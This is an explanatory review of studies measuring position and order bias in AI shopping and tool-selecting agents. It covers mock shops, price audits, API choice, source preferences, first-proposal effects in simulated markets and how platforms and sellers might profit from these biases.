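The top row's advantage, measured in price, apparently shrank far more when the prompt included "The user is price sensitive" than when it included a request to ignore position. Most of this came from Claude's reaction to price, which more than tripled compared with the standard prompt, while its preference for the top row fell by about half. A seller in the top row could then add only 11% to the price before losing the advantage.

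This suggests that users can protect themselves better by stating what they want than by warning the agent about order. But this works only for the feature they name. An agent that weighs price heavily won't pay much extra for the top row, but it can still use position to choose between two staplers at the same price. Under this prompt, Claude and GPT-4.1 still had a top-row coefficient of about 0.6, enough to give the top row 65% of the purchases on a page of identical products.

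In the text list, the request to ignore position barely changed Claude's preference for first place, from 2.010 to 1.947, but lowered GPT-4.1's from 1.078 to 0.743. When the prompt also included the sentence about price, Claude's preference fell to 1.150 and GPT-4.1's was no longer detectable.

### The bias can change without the shop changing

During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the finished Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues ran part of the experiment on both versions, changing only the order of the products. The top-row coefficient was −0.071 for the preview and 0.586 for its replacement.

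With the update, Gemini went from a very slight preference against the top row to a clear preference for it. On a page of identical products, these figures imply that the top row would get 48% of purchases before the update and 64% after it.

A model's position bias can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers repeated the main experiment in late September 2025, about two months after the first round. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were almost the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-row coefficient nearly doubled, from 0.344 to 0.659, and the top row's value rose from 17% to 40% of the price. The researchers can't tell from the outside whether Google altered the model, but a seller who still relied on the earlier figure would have greatly underestimated the top row's value.

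The update from the preview also changed which office lamp and which toilet paper Gemini chose most often, although the listings stayed the same. If a product's sales fell after an update, an auditor would therefore need shuffled trials to tell whether the new model was choosing it less because of the product itself or because of its position on the page.

### A much smaller price for the first slot

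In their July 2026 audit, Buecheler and colleagues also measured how large a price difference it takes to offset being listed first. The model chose between two identical products, without any sales sentences. They raised the price of one until the model picked the first-listed product half the time when it was the more expensive one. For several models, the price difference at that point was close to zero.

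| Model | Price value of the first slot | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.0% to 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 1.0% to 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | 1.2% to 11.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 1.4% to 6.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 8.8% to 21.0% |
| Nova Micro | at least 80% | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | at least 80% | none |

When identical products had equal prices, every one of these models chose the first almost every time. Yet a 2% price difference was enough to reverse GPT-4o's choice. Its bias therefore looks serious when measured by how often it chose the first product, but minor when measured by the price difference needed to change that choice.

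The narrow range for GPT-4o makes its figure look more precise than it is. The smallest price increase in the published results is 2%, at which GPT-4o had already almost stopped choosing the more expensive product. The 1.0% comes from drawing a straight line between 0% and 2%, and the true switching point could be anywhere in that interval.

The two models with figures of "at least 80%" barely reacted to price. When one of two identical products cost 80% more, Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, still chose it 44% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 42% of the time. Almost any preference in these models would convert into a large price difference, so their figures don't indicate an unusually strong order effect either.

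### Why the two estimates are so far apart

In one experiment, a good position was worth about double the price, and in the other about 1%. The main reason for the gap is probably that the two experiments produced very different sensitivities to price, because each figure is the position effect divided by that sensitivity. The experiments also tested different models almost a year apart, but this probably matters less.

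In the audit, raising a product's price by one percentage point lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing it by about 1.1. In the mock shop, a 1% increase lowered GPT-4.1's log-odds by about 0.016, roughly one-seventieth as much. If GPT-4.1 had kept its top-row coefficient of 1.045 but been as sensitive to price as GPT-4o was in the audit, the top row would have offset a price increase of just under 1%. This comparison between two models is rough, but it shows that a similar position effect can produce both results.

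The sensitivity differed because the audit used identical products. Price is the only sensible basis for choosing between two pairs of headphones with the same specifications and rating, so the cheaper pair is clearly better. A 1% saving is very little help in choosing among eight staplers that also differ in brand, size, rating and reviews.

Allouah and colleagues' results support this explanation. In a separate test, the listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the cheaper one 0.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.0% and GPT-4.1 9.3%. The conditional logit from the main experiment would predict that the agent picks it about 13% of the time, barely above chance among eight products. The logit fits choices among varied products, but its predictions are badly wrong when the products are nearly identical. The 77% share for Claude's top row is a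 prediction for that kind of page, and a tiny price difference would probably overturn it.

A similar test with ratings went less well. When one listing was rated 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1%, while Gemini always found it. So an agent that is very sensitive to small differences in one feature can overlook them in another.

The audit also tested products that were not identical. Buecheler and colleagues added the sentence "Recommended by audio experts" to one of two matched headphones and measured how much more it could cost before GPT-4o switched to the other. The premium was 25.7% when the endorsed product came first and 13.1% when it came second. Half the difference, 6.3%, is the value of the first slot, by the same reasoning as in the worked example with log-odds. When the added sentence instead claimed over 10,000 customers, the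 slot was worth about 3%. Both values are several times the 1% found for the same model and products without an added sentence.

The format may matter as well. The main audit used text, but in a separate test the researchers put both products in a single screenshot. At equal prices, the model chose the first product every time. When one product cost 30% more, the model still chose the first product 78% of the time, averaged over trials with the more expensive product first and trials with the cheaper one first. Even if the model always chose the first product when it was cheaper, it must have chosen the first product at least 56% of the time when it was more expensive. The first position in a screenshot would then be worth more than 30% of the price. The more expensive product also had a more attractive picture, which may explain some of this.

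Screenshots can't explain the whole gap, because first place in Allouah and colleagues' text list raised Claude's chance of choosing a product about as much as the top row of the page did. The number of options could also contribute. An agent can easily compare two prices, but with eight listings it may choose a good one near the top without noticing a slightly cheaper one below. Neither experiment varied only the number of products, so its effect is unknown.

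The audit's estimate is more useful when merchants sell nearly identical products, such as the same branded phone case. A merchant in a good slot could then charge a price-sensitive agent very little extra. If the user asks for "a good stapler", the products differ in many ways, and the mock shop is closer to the real task.

Buecheler and colleagues describe ABxLab, a framework by Cherep and colleagues that varies prices, ratings, product order and persuasive text for agents using several language models. Experiments with it found large and predictable shifts in the agents' choices. This general result is consistent with both estimates, since it shows that presentation matters but does not measure how much a slot is worth.

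### How agents compare with people

These figures don't show whether order matters more or less when an agent shops in place of a person, because that requires a comparison with human shoppers. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compares 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on people. The agents could open listings before choosing one, so Wadi and Ma could measure which listings an agent opened as well as which one it chose.

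The agents searched more extensively than people did. Like people, they were less likely to open lower-ranked listings, but rank had a smaller effect on them. The search model would predict this if opening a listing takes an agent less effort than it takes a person. Some of the difference may also arise because rank can have little effect on which listings an agent opens if it opens, say, nine out of ten.

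The agents were also least likely to open listings in the middle of the ranking, a pattern that the human data didn't show and that Wadi and Ma link to "lost in the middle". A seller who moves from tenth place to fifth would expect more visits from human shoppers but might get fewer from agents.

Position affected the final choice mainly at lower settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Higher effort also reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. This agrees with the document tests, where position affected the DeepSeek models' accuracy less when they were in "thinking" mode.

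The agents in the mock shop had to justify their choices and still strongly favoured the top row, so written reasoning doesn't necessarily help. A model can write reasons for a product it has already chosen, and it may be comparing the products first that reduces the bias. If so, a developer who lowers the reasoning effort to save money could unknowingly make the agent more dependent on order.

In Ursu's hotel data, rank affected people only when they chose which hotels to inspect. Combined with Wadi and Ma's results, this suggests that rank affects a low-effort agent less than a person when it decides what to open, and more when it decides what to buy. The overall effect on sales could be larger or smaller for the agent than for a person. The comparison is indirect because the human data came from real shoppers with their own money and tastes, so a difference between the two groups could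 come from the setting as well as the shopper.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, offer a comparison from outside shopping. They tested 13 language models in an adaptation of Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people chose songs to download and could sometimes see how often others had downloaded them. In their version, each agent saw the titles of 48 invented songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

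In one condition, agents saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order. In another, the most recommended songs came first, so order reinforced popularity. The researchers measured how much the recommendations differed from those of agents who saw no counts. Putting popular songs first increased this difference in 12 of the 13 models, by an average of 65% excluding Claude Sonnet 4.6.

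People were much less influenced than the models in both conditions, but sorting the list by popularity seems to have affected people proportionally more than it affected the average model. The models' average distance was about nine times the human figure when the order was random and about four times when popular songs came first. For both ratios to hold, the human figure must have risen roughly three- to fourfold.

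This isn't a clean measure of position bias, because the agents were told that the list was in order of popularity and so had a reason to pay attention to the top. The human figures come from two separate experiments, one with songs in a grid and the other in a list, and people heard music while the models read lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model is more sensitive to order than a person just because it is easier to influence in general.

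### What a live shop would add

The experiments with the mock shop, the price audit and the song lists all randomized order outside any working shopping service. Allouah and colleagues note that their agents couldn't scroll, read reviews, visit several pages or return to an earlier product, and knew nothing about the individual user. Buecheler and colleagues say that their audit doesn't predict behaviour in a live shop, where sales messages compete with search, reviews and several steps of navigation.

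These omissions could change the estimates in either direction. An agent told that its user wants a small red stapler will find fewer products equally suitable, so order will decide fewer of its choices. But if the agent has to search, order also affects which products it opens, and it can't buy a product it never opens. In a real session, offers may also arrive one after another, so the agent may accept an early one before a better one appears.

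Ursu's work with Expedia's data provides a model for a direct test. A shop would randomize the order of results for some of the agents that visit it, and record which listings they open and which they buy. If it also varied prices at random, it could estimate what each slot is worth to agents shopping for real users. The shop would also learn how much it could charge sellers for those slots, which gives it a commercial reason to run the test and perhaps to keep the results private.

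## Tools, sources and offers that arrive over time

Users can't see the alternatives for many of the choices an agent makes. A shopper can open the page an agent bought from and look at the other products, but if a user asks about tomorrow's weather, the agent may pick one of five forecasting services and show only the forecast. The developer's software usually sets the order of the tools and a search engine sets the order of the sources, while competing offers may arrive in whatever order the sellers reply.

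### Interchangeable tools

An agent's tools are outside services that it can call, usually through an application programming interface (API), which sets the format of requests and replies. Online directories list many APIs that do the same job. In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a test from ten groups of five interchangeable APIs, for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation. They grouped APIs with similar descriptions, used GPT-4 to remove any that did a different job, and checked the groups by hand. They then had GPT-4 write 100 requests for each group that any of the five APIs could satisfy.

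The models read each request with the five APIs, wrote a short piece of reasoning and called at most one API. The researchers ran every request five times and rotated the list by one place each time, so each API appeared once in every position. They measured position bias as

$$\delta_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|$$

where $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to slot *i*. This is the share of choices that would have to move to another slot to make all five equal. Tool bias uses the same formula, with the share that went to each API. An agent that always called the first API would score 0.8 for position and 0 for tool, while one that always called the same API would score the reverse. With 500 choices per group, chance alone would give about 0.04 on either measure.

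| Model | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |

Every model had both biases. If DeepSeek and Qwen3-235B favoured only the first slot, their scores would mean that DeepSeek called the first API about 70% of the time and Qwen3-235B called it 37% of the time.

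Blankenstein and colleagues also average the two measures into one score, which is 0.377 for both DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini. This average is hard to interpret, because an agent that always called the first API and an agent that always called the same API, wherever it was listed, would both score 0.4. The difference matters because shuffling the list spreads the benefit of a good slot among the providers but does not remove a preference for one provider.

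Within a group, models usually had a strong bias toward either an API or a position, and a weak bias of the other kind. The researchers conclude that models rely more on position when no API clearly dominates, which fits the general pattern that order matters most when options are closely matched. Part of this trade-off is arithmetic, though, because a model that calls the same API in all five rotations uses every position equally. It therefore shows no position bias, even if order would strongly affect its choice between more closely matched APIs.

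Tool bias depended heavily on how well an API's description matched the request, and exposure to an API in training added to the bias. Further training Qwen3-8B on 3.5 million tokens of text about one API raised that API's share of choices from 0.6% to 12.8%.

### The same model can favour either slot

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested order more directly by giving models two tools with identical listings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini both chose the first tool about 86% of the time. In a separate exploratory test with two neutral listings, DeepSeek-V3 and four OpenAI models also favoured the first tool, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only 21% of the time.

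Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite in the price audit by Buecheler and colleagues, where it almost always chose the first of two identical products at equal prices. The two studies used different prompts and answer formats, and Wang's result for Claude is exploratory. Still, it would be unsafe to call a model "primacy-biased" without saying what it was choosing.

The direction of the bias also changed with the content of the listings. In the table, a positive gap means GPT-5.4-nano chose the first tool more often.

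| The two listings | Gap between first and second slot |
|---|---|
| Identical | +72 points |
| Equivalent, with no sales language | +47 points |
| One tool doesn't cover the region or language needed | 0 points |
| One tool's numeric limit is too small, and its listing praises it | −71 points |

The last row covers cases such as a request to email 120 people, where one tool allows 500 recipients and the other allows three but is advertised as "world-class". Nano chose the capable tool in 49% of these trials. Together with the gap, this implies that it chose the capable tool about 85% of the time when that tool came second and about 14% when it came first, so order often determined whether the agent chose a tool that could do the job.

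Wang made the comparisons in the table after seeing the data, and they cover one small model with lists of two. Still, they show that a swap test on identical listings can miss the cases that matter most to a user. When the listings showed the limits in separate fields without sales text, the gap shrank from −71 to −20 points, possibly because the two numbers were easier to compare.

Wording could also outweigh order. Nano chose a tool with four kinds of praise 98% of the time when it was in the second slot, and a plain tool 76% of the time when it was in the first. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 82% and 86%, so praise and the first slot had about the same effect.

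### A filter followed by a random draw

An agent normally decides which tools can do a job and which one to use at the same time. Blankenstein and colleagues propose separating these decisions. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reads the list and returns every API that could satisfy the request. Ordinary software then picks one of these at random, and the agent receives only that API.

The table shows the effect on GPT-4.1 mini.

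| | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.338 | 0.422 |
| After | 0.108 | 0.079 |

Position bias fell by about four fifths, to not far above chance level. The random draw can't favour a slot, so any real bias remaining must come from the filter or from the agent's failure to use the API it received.

The researchers tested the filter separately on 1,000 requests, each with eight APIs of which two to five were suitable. Of the APIs it kept, 99.6% were suitable, but it kept only 89% of the suitable ones. When exactly two APIs were suitable, it dropped one of them in 46% of requests, which left the random draw with a single candidate. If the filter tends to drop the same provider, or APIs that come late in the list, it brings back the bias that the draw was meant to remove.

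The method also assumes that the suitable tools are equally good. The researchers grouped APIs by function, but two translation services can differ in speed, price and reliability. A random draw treats the providers fairly, but a user would do better if the agent learned which service works best. In the weather group, one of the five APIs still got less than its share after the correction, perhaps because GPT-4.1 mini had trouble calling it correctly, which would mean the five weren't interchangeable for that model.

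### Sources that the agent finds for itself

*Source Preference in the Wild* tested whether 12 models favoured some websites over others. The models were given a web search tool and 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and academic papers. A model wrote a query, received up to ten results, and either selected one or more or searched again.

Two results can't occupy the same slot in the same list, so to control for position, the researchers showed each list in every rotation, which takes ten runs for a list of ten. To compare a hotel on Booking.com with one on Expedia, they checked whether the agent selected each hotel when it was in slot three, and did the same for every other slot. They compared only items that met the same requirements, according to a language model that couldn't see where the items came from. They then used a statistical model to combine the comparisons into a score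 for each source, which estimates how many percentage points more often the agent selects its items than those of an average source.

Rotation balances position but barely changes an item's neighbours, so an item that follows a poor one will do so in nearly every run. Blankenstein and colleagues found that, for GPT-3.5, switching from rotation to random shuffling changed each API's share by at most about ten points, and some of that change was probably due to chance.

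With position controlled in this way, the models still had substantial preferences among sources. For the four most common sources in each of the three domains, the model significantly favoured or avoided the source in 110 of the 144 combinations of model and source. The median score was +15 points for favoured sources and −18 for avoided ones. All 12 models favoured Walmart and ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

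The preference could also lead agents to choose worse items. The researchers paired items so that one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of them. When both sources were neutral, the median model selected the worse item 19% of the time. This rose to 68% when the worse item came from a favoured source and the better one from an avoided source, and fell to 2% when the sources were reversed.

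Items that meet the same requirements can still differ in other ways, such as how clearly they are described, and this could explain some of the effect. Two further experiments suggest that the source itself matters. Hiding the web addresses and source names narrowed the difference between favoured and avoided sources by about 12 points. Swapping the source labels on two items while keeping their text often had a larger effect. For every model in every domain, the same item did better under the favoured label, by 2.5 to 64.7 points.

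Agents may favour a source partly because they treat it as evidence about facts missing from the listing. Some agents justified choosing a product with no listed price by reasoning that the retailer was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, all five models tested chose the favoured source less often, by 3 to 28 points. Similarly, a shopper might treat a high rank as a sign of quality that the listing doesn't show.

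An audit that found an agent chose one website most of the time would need to control for both position and source before attributing the result to either. The scores don't show how much order mattered in the original searches. They also don't measure an earlier effect of order, since an agent may accept something on the first page of results and never search again.

### When the first proposal wins

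Offers that arrive one at a time have an order even if nobody arranges them in a list. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) studied this in *Magentic Marketplace*, using a simulated market in which an assistant agent represents a customer and a service agent represents each business. The assistant searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives order proposals with items and prices, and pays for one.

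The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, which formed one market for Mexican restaurants and one for contractors. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music, and a purchase that missed any of these had no value. The researchers told the assistant to find the business that met every requirement at the lowest price. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models.

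The first experiment tested list order, using search results with three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small Qwen3-4B model chose the third business 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. Every model the researchers tested chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

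The ratio is the first proposal's share of purchases divided by the third's. For GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, it was 60% divided by 13.3%, or 4.5, well below the headline range. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions, so the third's share was zero and the ratio can't be calculated. The ratio also exaggerates differences when the third's share is small. If the first proposal is chosen 90% of the time, the ratio is 10 when the third is chosen 9% of the time and 30 when the third is chosen 3% of the time, although the first seller's sales are the same.

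More importantly, the ratio compares early and late proposals without measuring their quality, so it doesn't show how much cheaper or better a late one would have to be to win. Measuring that would require varying the price of late proposals, as the shop experiments did for slots. If the proposals are equally good, the customer loses nothing by accepting the first and saves time.

The cost appears when offers differ. Suppose prices for the same job are spread evenly between £10 and £20. (These numbers are invented.) An agent that always accepts the first offer pays £15 on average, while one that waits for three and takes the cheapest pays £12.50. With an offer of price *p* in hand, the expected saving from seeing one more is

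$$\frac{(p-10)^2}{20}$$

At £15, the expected saving from waiting for one more offer is £1.25. If waiting costs the user 5p, the agent should accept the first offer only if it is £11 or less, which happens one time in ten. Accepting nearly every first offer makes sense only if waiting is expensive or the offers hardly vary.

Another market experiment suggests how early acceptance might harm customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning). The researchers suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may then arrive first. They didn't test this explanation, and most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list.

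### Stopping early or preferring the first

An agent that favours the first proposal may have paid before any other arrived, or it may have seen several and preferred the earliest. Only the second case is position bias in the strict sense, because in the first the agent never compares proposals.

Purchase shares alone can't distinguish an agent that accepts the first proposal before seeing the others from one that compares them all but is biased towards the first. Suppose an agent accepts the first proposal immediately 85% of the time, and otherwise waits for all three and picks fairly among them. It buys from the first seller 90% of the time and from each of the others 5% of the time. A second agent that always waits for all three but is biased towards the first could produce the same shares. If the market delivered all the proposals together, the first agent would choose fairly, but the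 second would still be biased, and the market could only spread the effect across sellers by shuffling the proposals.

Bansal and colleagues think that early stopping is the main cause. They say the agents settled for the first acceptable offer, and those with a 100% rate never waited to compare. The list test supports this explanation, because three of the same models showed almost no position bias when all the businesses were in view. But choosing a business from a list of names and descriptions differs from choosing among complete offers, and the price audit found strong first-slot preferences between identical products. Bansal and colleagues didn't report a condition in which every proposal arrived before the agent could pay, which would have shown whether early stopping was the main cause.

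They also suggest that the bias may be a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions over time, because it appeared in every model. The evidence doesn't establish this, since all the models worked within the same market software. If that software prompts an agent to act whenever a message arrives, it could make any model more likely to accept offers early.

*CAVEAT* (2026) provides separate evidence of early stopping. It tests agents in online shops that use ranking, recommendations and placement to steer purchases. The researchers read 200 randomly chosen runs in full and identified "premature search closure" as a failure distinct from comparing products badly. In failed runs, the agent often chose an acceptable product after comparing only a few visible options. Agents searched more widely in successful runs. However, they often said they had searched enough in both successful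 and failed runs, so that statement is a poor sign of a thorough search.

Early stopping also makes an agent's other preferences hard to measure. If an agent always takes the first offer, its choices don't show how it weighs price against quality. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, therefore requires a model to overcome the first-proposal effect before it interprets the model's preferences.

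An early offer can influence a deal even when the agent doesn't accept it. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), language models bargained over a camera. A seller's opening price of $550 generally led to a higher final price than one of $520, and the average final price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. This is anchoring, in which later numbers end up closer to the initial one. Anchoring could make a later offer look better or worse than it is, but it doesn't by itself make an agent stop searching.

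### The latest result in a long run

The marketplace results look like a primacy effect in order of arrival, but they could also involve recency. When the first proposal arrives, it is the latest message the agent has read, so an agent that tends to act on whatever it read last would also accept it.

Long tasks should make any recency effect easier to see. After twenty steps, the first search results may be tens of thousands of tokens back, while the latest tool result comes immediately before the next decision. Distance penalties and the spike in influence near the end of the input both suggest that the latest result could have extra weight. The *HELMET* results also suggest this, but they concern finding a fact, and there is little evidence about how agents choose between options found at different steps.

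The closest research is on agent memory, and most of it aims to improve memory rather than measure position bias. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) points out that the software around an agent may shorten, summarise or filter the earlier parts of a run. This could produce a recency effect even in a model with no position bias, because the agent can't choose an option that is no longer in its input.

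Keeping everything in the input may not be enough either, because according to *MemArbiter* (2026), available information can still fail to influence an agent's decision if the software gives it low priority or presents it poorly. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which stored memories stay active after newer evidence has made them less relevant or reliable. An agent with this problem might stick with an early favourite when it should switch. None of this work gives a reason to assume that the latest option usually wins.

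Researchers could test whether the order in which results arrive biases an agent's choice by applying the swap test to a recorded run. This would be fairer than counting how often agents choose the last thing they found, because agents refine their searches as they go and the latest result is often the best. The researchers would take a run in which an agent looked up two similar staplers at different steps, exchange the two results, and have the model choose again from the edited record. They would have to move or remove any notes the agent wrote about each stapler, since those notes also have a position. They could then add unrelated steps between the two results to see whether distance matters, while keeping the record short enough that the software doesn't cut any of it.

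## Can platforms and sellers exploit order?

Whoever decides which options go in an agent's preferred slots can make money from that preference. Several companies influence that decision, and they don't all profit from the same order.

### Who sets the order

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chatbot with search handles a request for a product. The model turns the request into queries and sends them to search engines such as Google's or Amazon's. The chatbot's developer chose those engines when designing the system, so users and sellers have no say. Each engine returns a ranked list, and the model reorders and summarises the results.

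A shop may rank products by both relevance and payments from sellers. The assistant may then merge lists from several shops, keep only the first few results and sort them again before the model chooses. Even with a headless interface, the shop has influence because it decides the order of the records in the feed.

Jin and colleagues tested whether AI assistants would undo a shop's ranking by giving GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 lists of ten products from Amazon's search. The models largely kept Amazon's order, and the last product never reached the top five. The test doesn't isolate position bias, because Amazon may have put the least relevant product last and the models may have agreed.

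| What affects the choice | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Which shops and search engines the assistant uses | The assistant's developer |
| Rank in a shop's results or data feed | The marketplace |
| Paid placement | The marketplace sets the terms and sellers bid |
| Badges such as "Overall Pick" | The marketplace |
| Product text | The seller |
| Number of listings | The seller, within the marketplace's rules |
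| Speed of reply to an agent | The seller |
| Order in the model's input | The assistant's developer |

One company can control both how products are ranked and how an AI assistant reads the ranking. Amazon, for example, runs both a marketplace and a shopping assistant, Rufus. A developer that takes payments inside its assistant, as OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in September 2025, may also gain a financial interest in which sellers come first.

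Sellers can't set their own rank, but they can sometimes get a similar advantage. In Magentic Marketplace, replying first was enough to win most sales. A seller might also list the same product twice. If an agent treats the copies as separate products, a seller with two of eight equally attractive listings would get 25% of sales, instead of 12.5% with one, and would have two chances at a favoured slot.

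### What a platform gains by promoting worse products

The mock-shop results make it possible to estimate how much worse a product can be and still sell because of its position. For Claude Sonnet 4, the best slot was the second from the left in the top row. Compared with the bottom-right corner, that slot added 1.224 for the row and 0.557 for the column, or 1.78 in log-odds. A full rating star added 4.91, so the slot was worth

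$$\frac{1.78}{4.91} = 0.36 \text{ stars}$$

A stapler rated 4.14 in the best slot would therefore be as likely to sell as an otherwise equal stapler rated 4.50 in the bottom-right corner. Claude's worst slot was the bottom left, with a column coefficient of −0.297. The gap between the best and worst slots was 2.08, equivalent to 0.42 stars.

These differences are within the range of ratings that Allouah and colleagues tested. But the logit model is unreliable for nearly identical products, so the 0.36-star figure is more reliable for pages where brands, prices and reviews also differ.

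Now suppose that every stapler costs £10 and the platform takes a 10% commission from sellers of the better staplers and 15% from sellers of staplers rated 0.36 stars lower. These prices and commissions are invented. The table shows how Claude's choices would affect the platform's income on a page of eight staplers.

| Products and layout | Purchases of lower-rated staplers | Commission per purchase |
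|---|---|---|
| One lower-rated stapler, in the bottom-right corner | 0.8% | £1.00 |
| One lower-rated stapler, in the best slot | 5.9% | £1.03 |
| Four lower-rated staplers, in the bottom row | 4.8% | £1.02 |
| Four lower-rated staplers, in the top row | 36.7% | £1.18 |

Promoting one worse stapler earns the platform less than 3p extra per purchase, because Claude usually buys one of the seven better ones. Rearranging the whole page so that worse staplers fill the top row earns it 16p extra, an increase of about 16%, but lowers the average rating of the staplers bought by 0.11 stars. The rearrangement would stop being profitable if it drove away more than about 13% of purchases.

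The platform could instead sell the best slot. With eight identical products, moving one there from the bottom-right corner raises its share from 4.5% to 27%. A seller who makes £4 on each stapler would gain about 90p per shopping request from the move, and might pay nearly that much for it.

### Exploitation without an agreement

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Felipe Affonso simulates a market in which a platform and six sellers learn by trial and error how to profit from a shopping agent's biases. The sellers' products range from 0.90 to 0.20 in quality and from 0.49 to 0.32 in price.

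In each round, the platform decides how much to rank products by quality and how much by sellers' bids. It also decides which product gets a badge and whether to show a decoy, an option meant to make another product look better. Each seller chooses how much to bid and how aggressively to tailor its product text to the agent. A product's ranking score is

$$(1-w)q_i + w\frac{b_i}{2}$$

where $q_i$ is its quality, $b_i$ is the seller's bid of 0, 1 or 2, and *w* is the weight on bids.

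The agent in the simulation isn't a language model. It chooses by a logit formula, in which each product has the utility

$$U_i = 0.15q_i - 0.30p_i + B_i$$

where $p_i$ is the price and $B_i$ combines four channels of bias:

- **Position** adds 0.90 for the top three places, another 0.40 for first place and 0.15 for last place.
- **Endorsement** adds 1.20 for a badge, while a "Sponsored" label subtracts 0.35.
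- **Manipulation** adds up to 0.50 for each of three levels of effort on the text. It has its full effect in first place and about half as much in the middle.
- **Decoys** add 0.40 to the product that they are meant to promote.

The platform and sellers use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. They usually choose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes try another at random. They don't communicate, but their learning uses recent average bids and levels of manipulation.

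The platform earns more when it gives weight to bids, and sellers win more sales when they tailor their text. Each can profit without knowing why the agent responds as it does and without an agreement with the other. Price-fixing is different because each seller is tempted to undercut its rivals, so the sellers need some way to prevent it.

Affonso ran 100 simulations of 20,000 rounds each and measured consumer surplus, defined as a product's quality minus its price.

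| Who learns | Average consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learned, shoppers lost more than twice the 17.4% they would have lost if the separate effects had added up. Ranking by quality puts good products in the places where persuasive text works best, so the sellers' efforts help shoppers find them, but when the platform ranks by bids, the same efforts can help worse products.

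Affonso instead attributes the sellers' helpful effect to better sellers having higher margins, which let them invest more in their text. But his published payoff formula includes no cost for working on the text, so the link between visibility and persuasion seems a better explanation.

The sellers' profits also fell, by 21.5%, while the platform gained only 0.027 per round. The combined surplus of shoppers, sellers and platform fell by 24.6%, from 0.629 to 0.474. The paper also gives a loss of 20.4%, but that figure subtracts the platform's gain a second time. Since the sellers would have earned more under the fair ranking, the result looks more like an arms race that benefits the platform than collusion in the usual sense.

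### Which results depend on the assumptions

The simulated agent gives quality so little weight that, without its biases, it would choose almost at random. Its utility for the best product is only 0.054 higher than for the worst, which is about the difference a hundredth of a rating star makes to Claude in the mock shop. It finds good products mainly because the fair platform puts them at the top and gives the best one a badge.

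Affonso's formula reproduces the fair-market surplus of 0.303 for the biased agent, but gives only about 0.139 for an agent with no biases. Shoppers in this market are therefore better off with the biased agent than with an unbiased one, even after the 37.1% loss when the platform and sellers exploit it. Affonso reports that exploitation does almost no harm to shoppers with an unbiased agent, but those shoppers start with a much lower surplus.

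His estimate that fixing position bias would remove nearly 80% of the harm has the same problem. It comes from a simulation in which position was the only bias. When he removed position bias and kept the other three, the loss fell from 37.1% to 13.6%, a reduction of 63%. But the fair-market surplus would also fall, to about 0.216. Shoppers would end up with about 0.19 whether or not the agent had position bias, because it still couldn't recognise a good product.

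The loss to shoppers also depends on how the platform earns money. In the main simulation, it earns money only from winning bids, so a fair ranking earns it nothing. When Affonso added a commission on every sale, the loss fell to 22.2% at a 5% commission, 14.3% at 10% and 10.0% at 20%. A commission gives the platform more reason to maintain sales, though it may still favour sellers who pay a higher rate.

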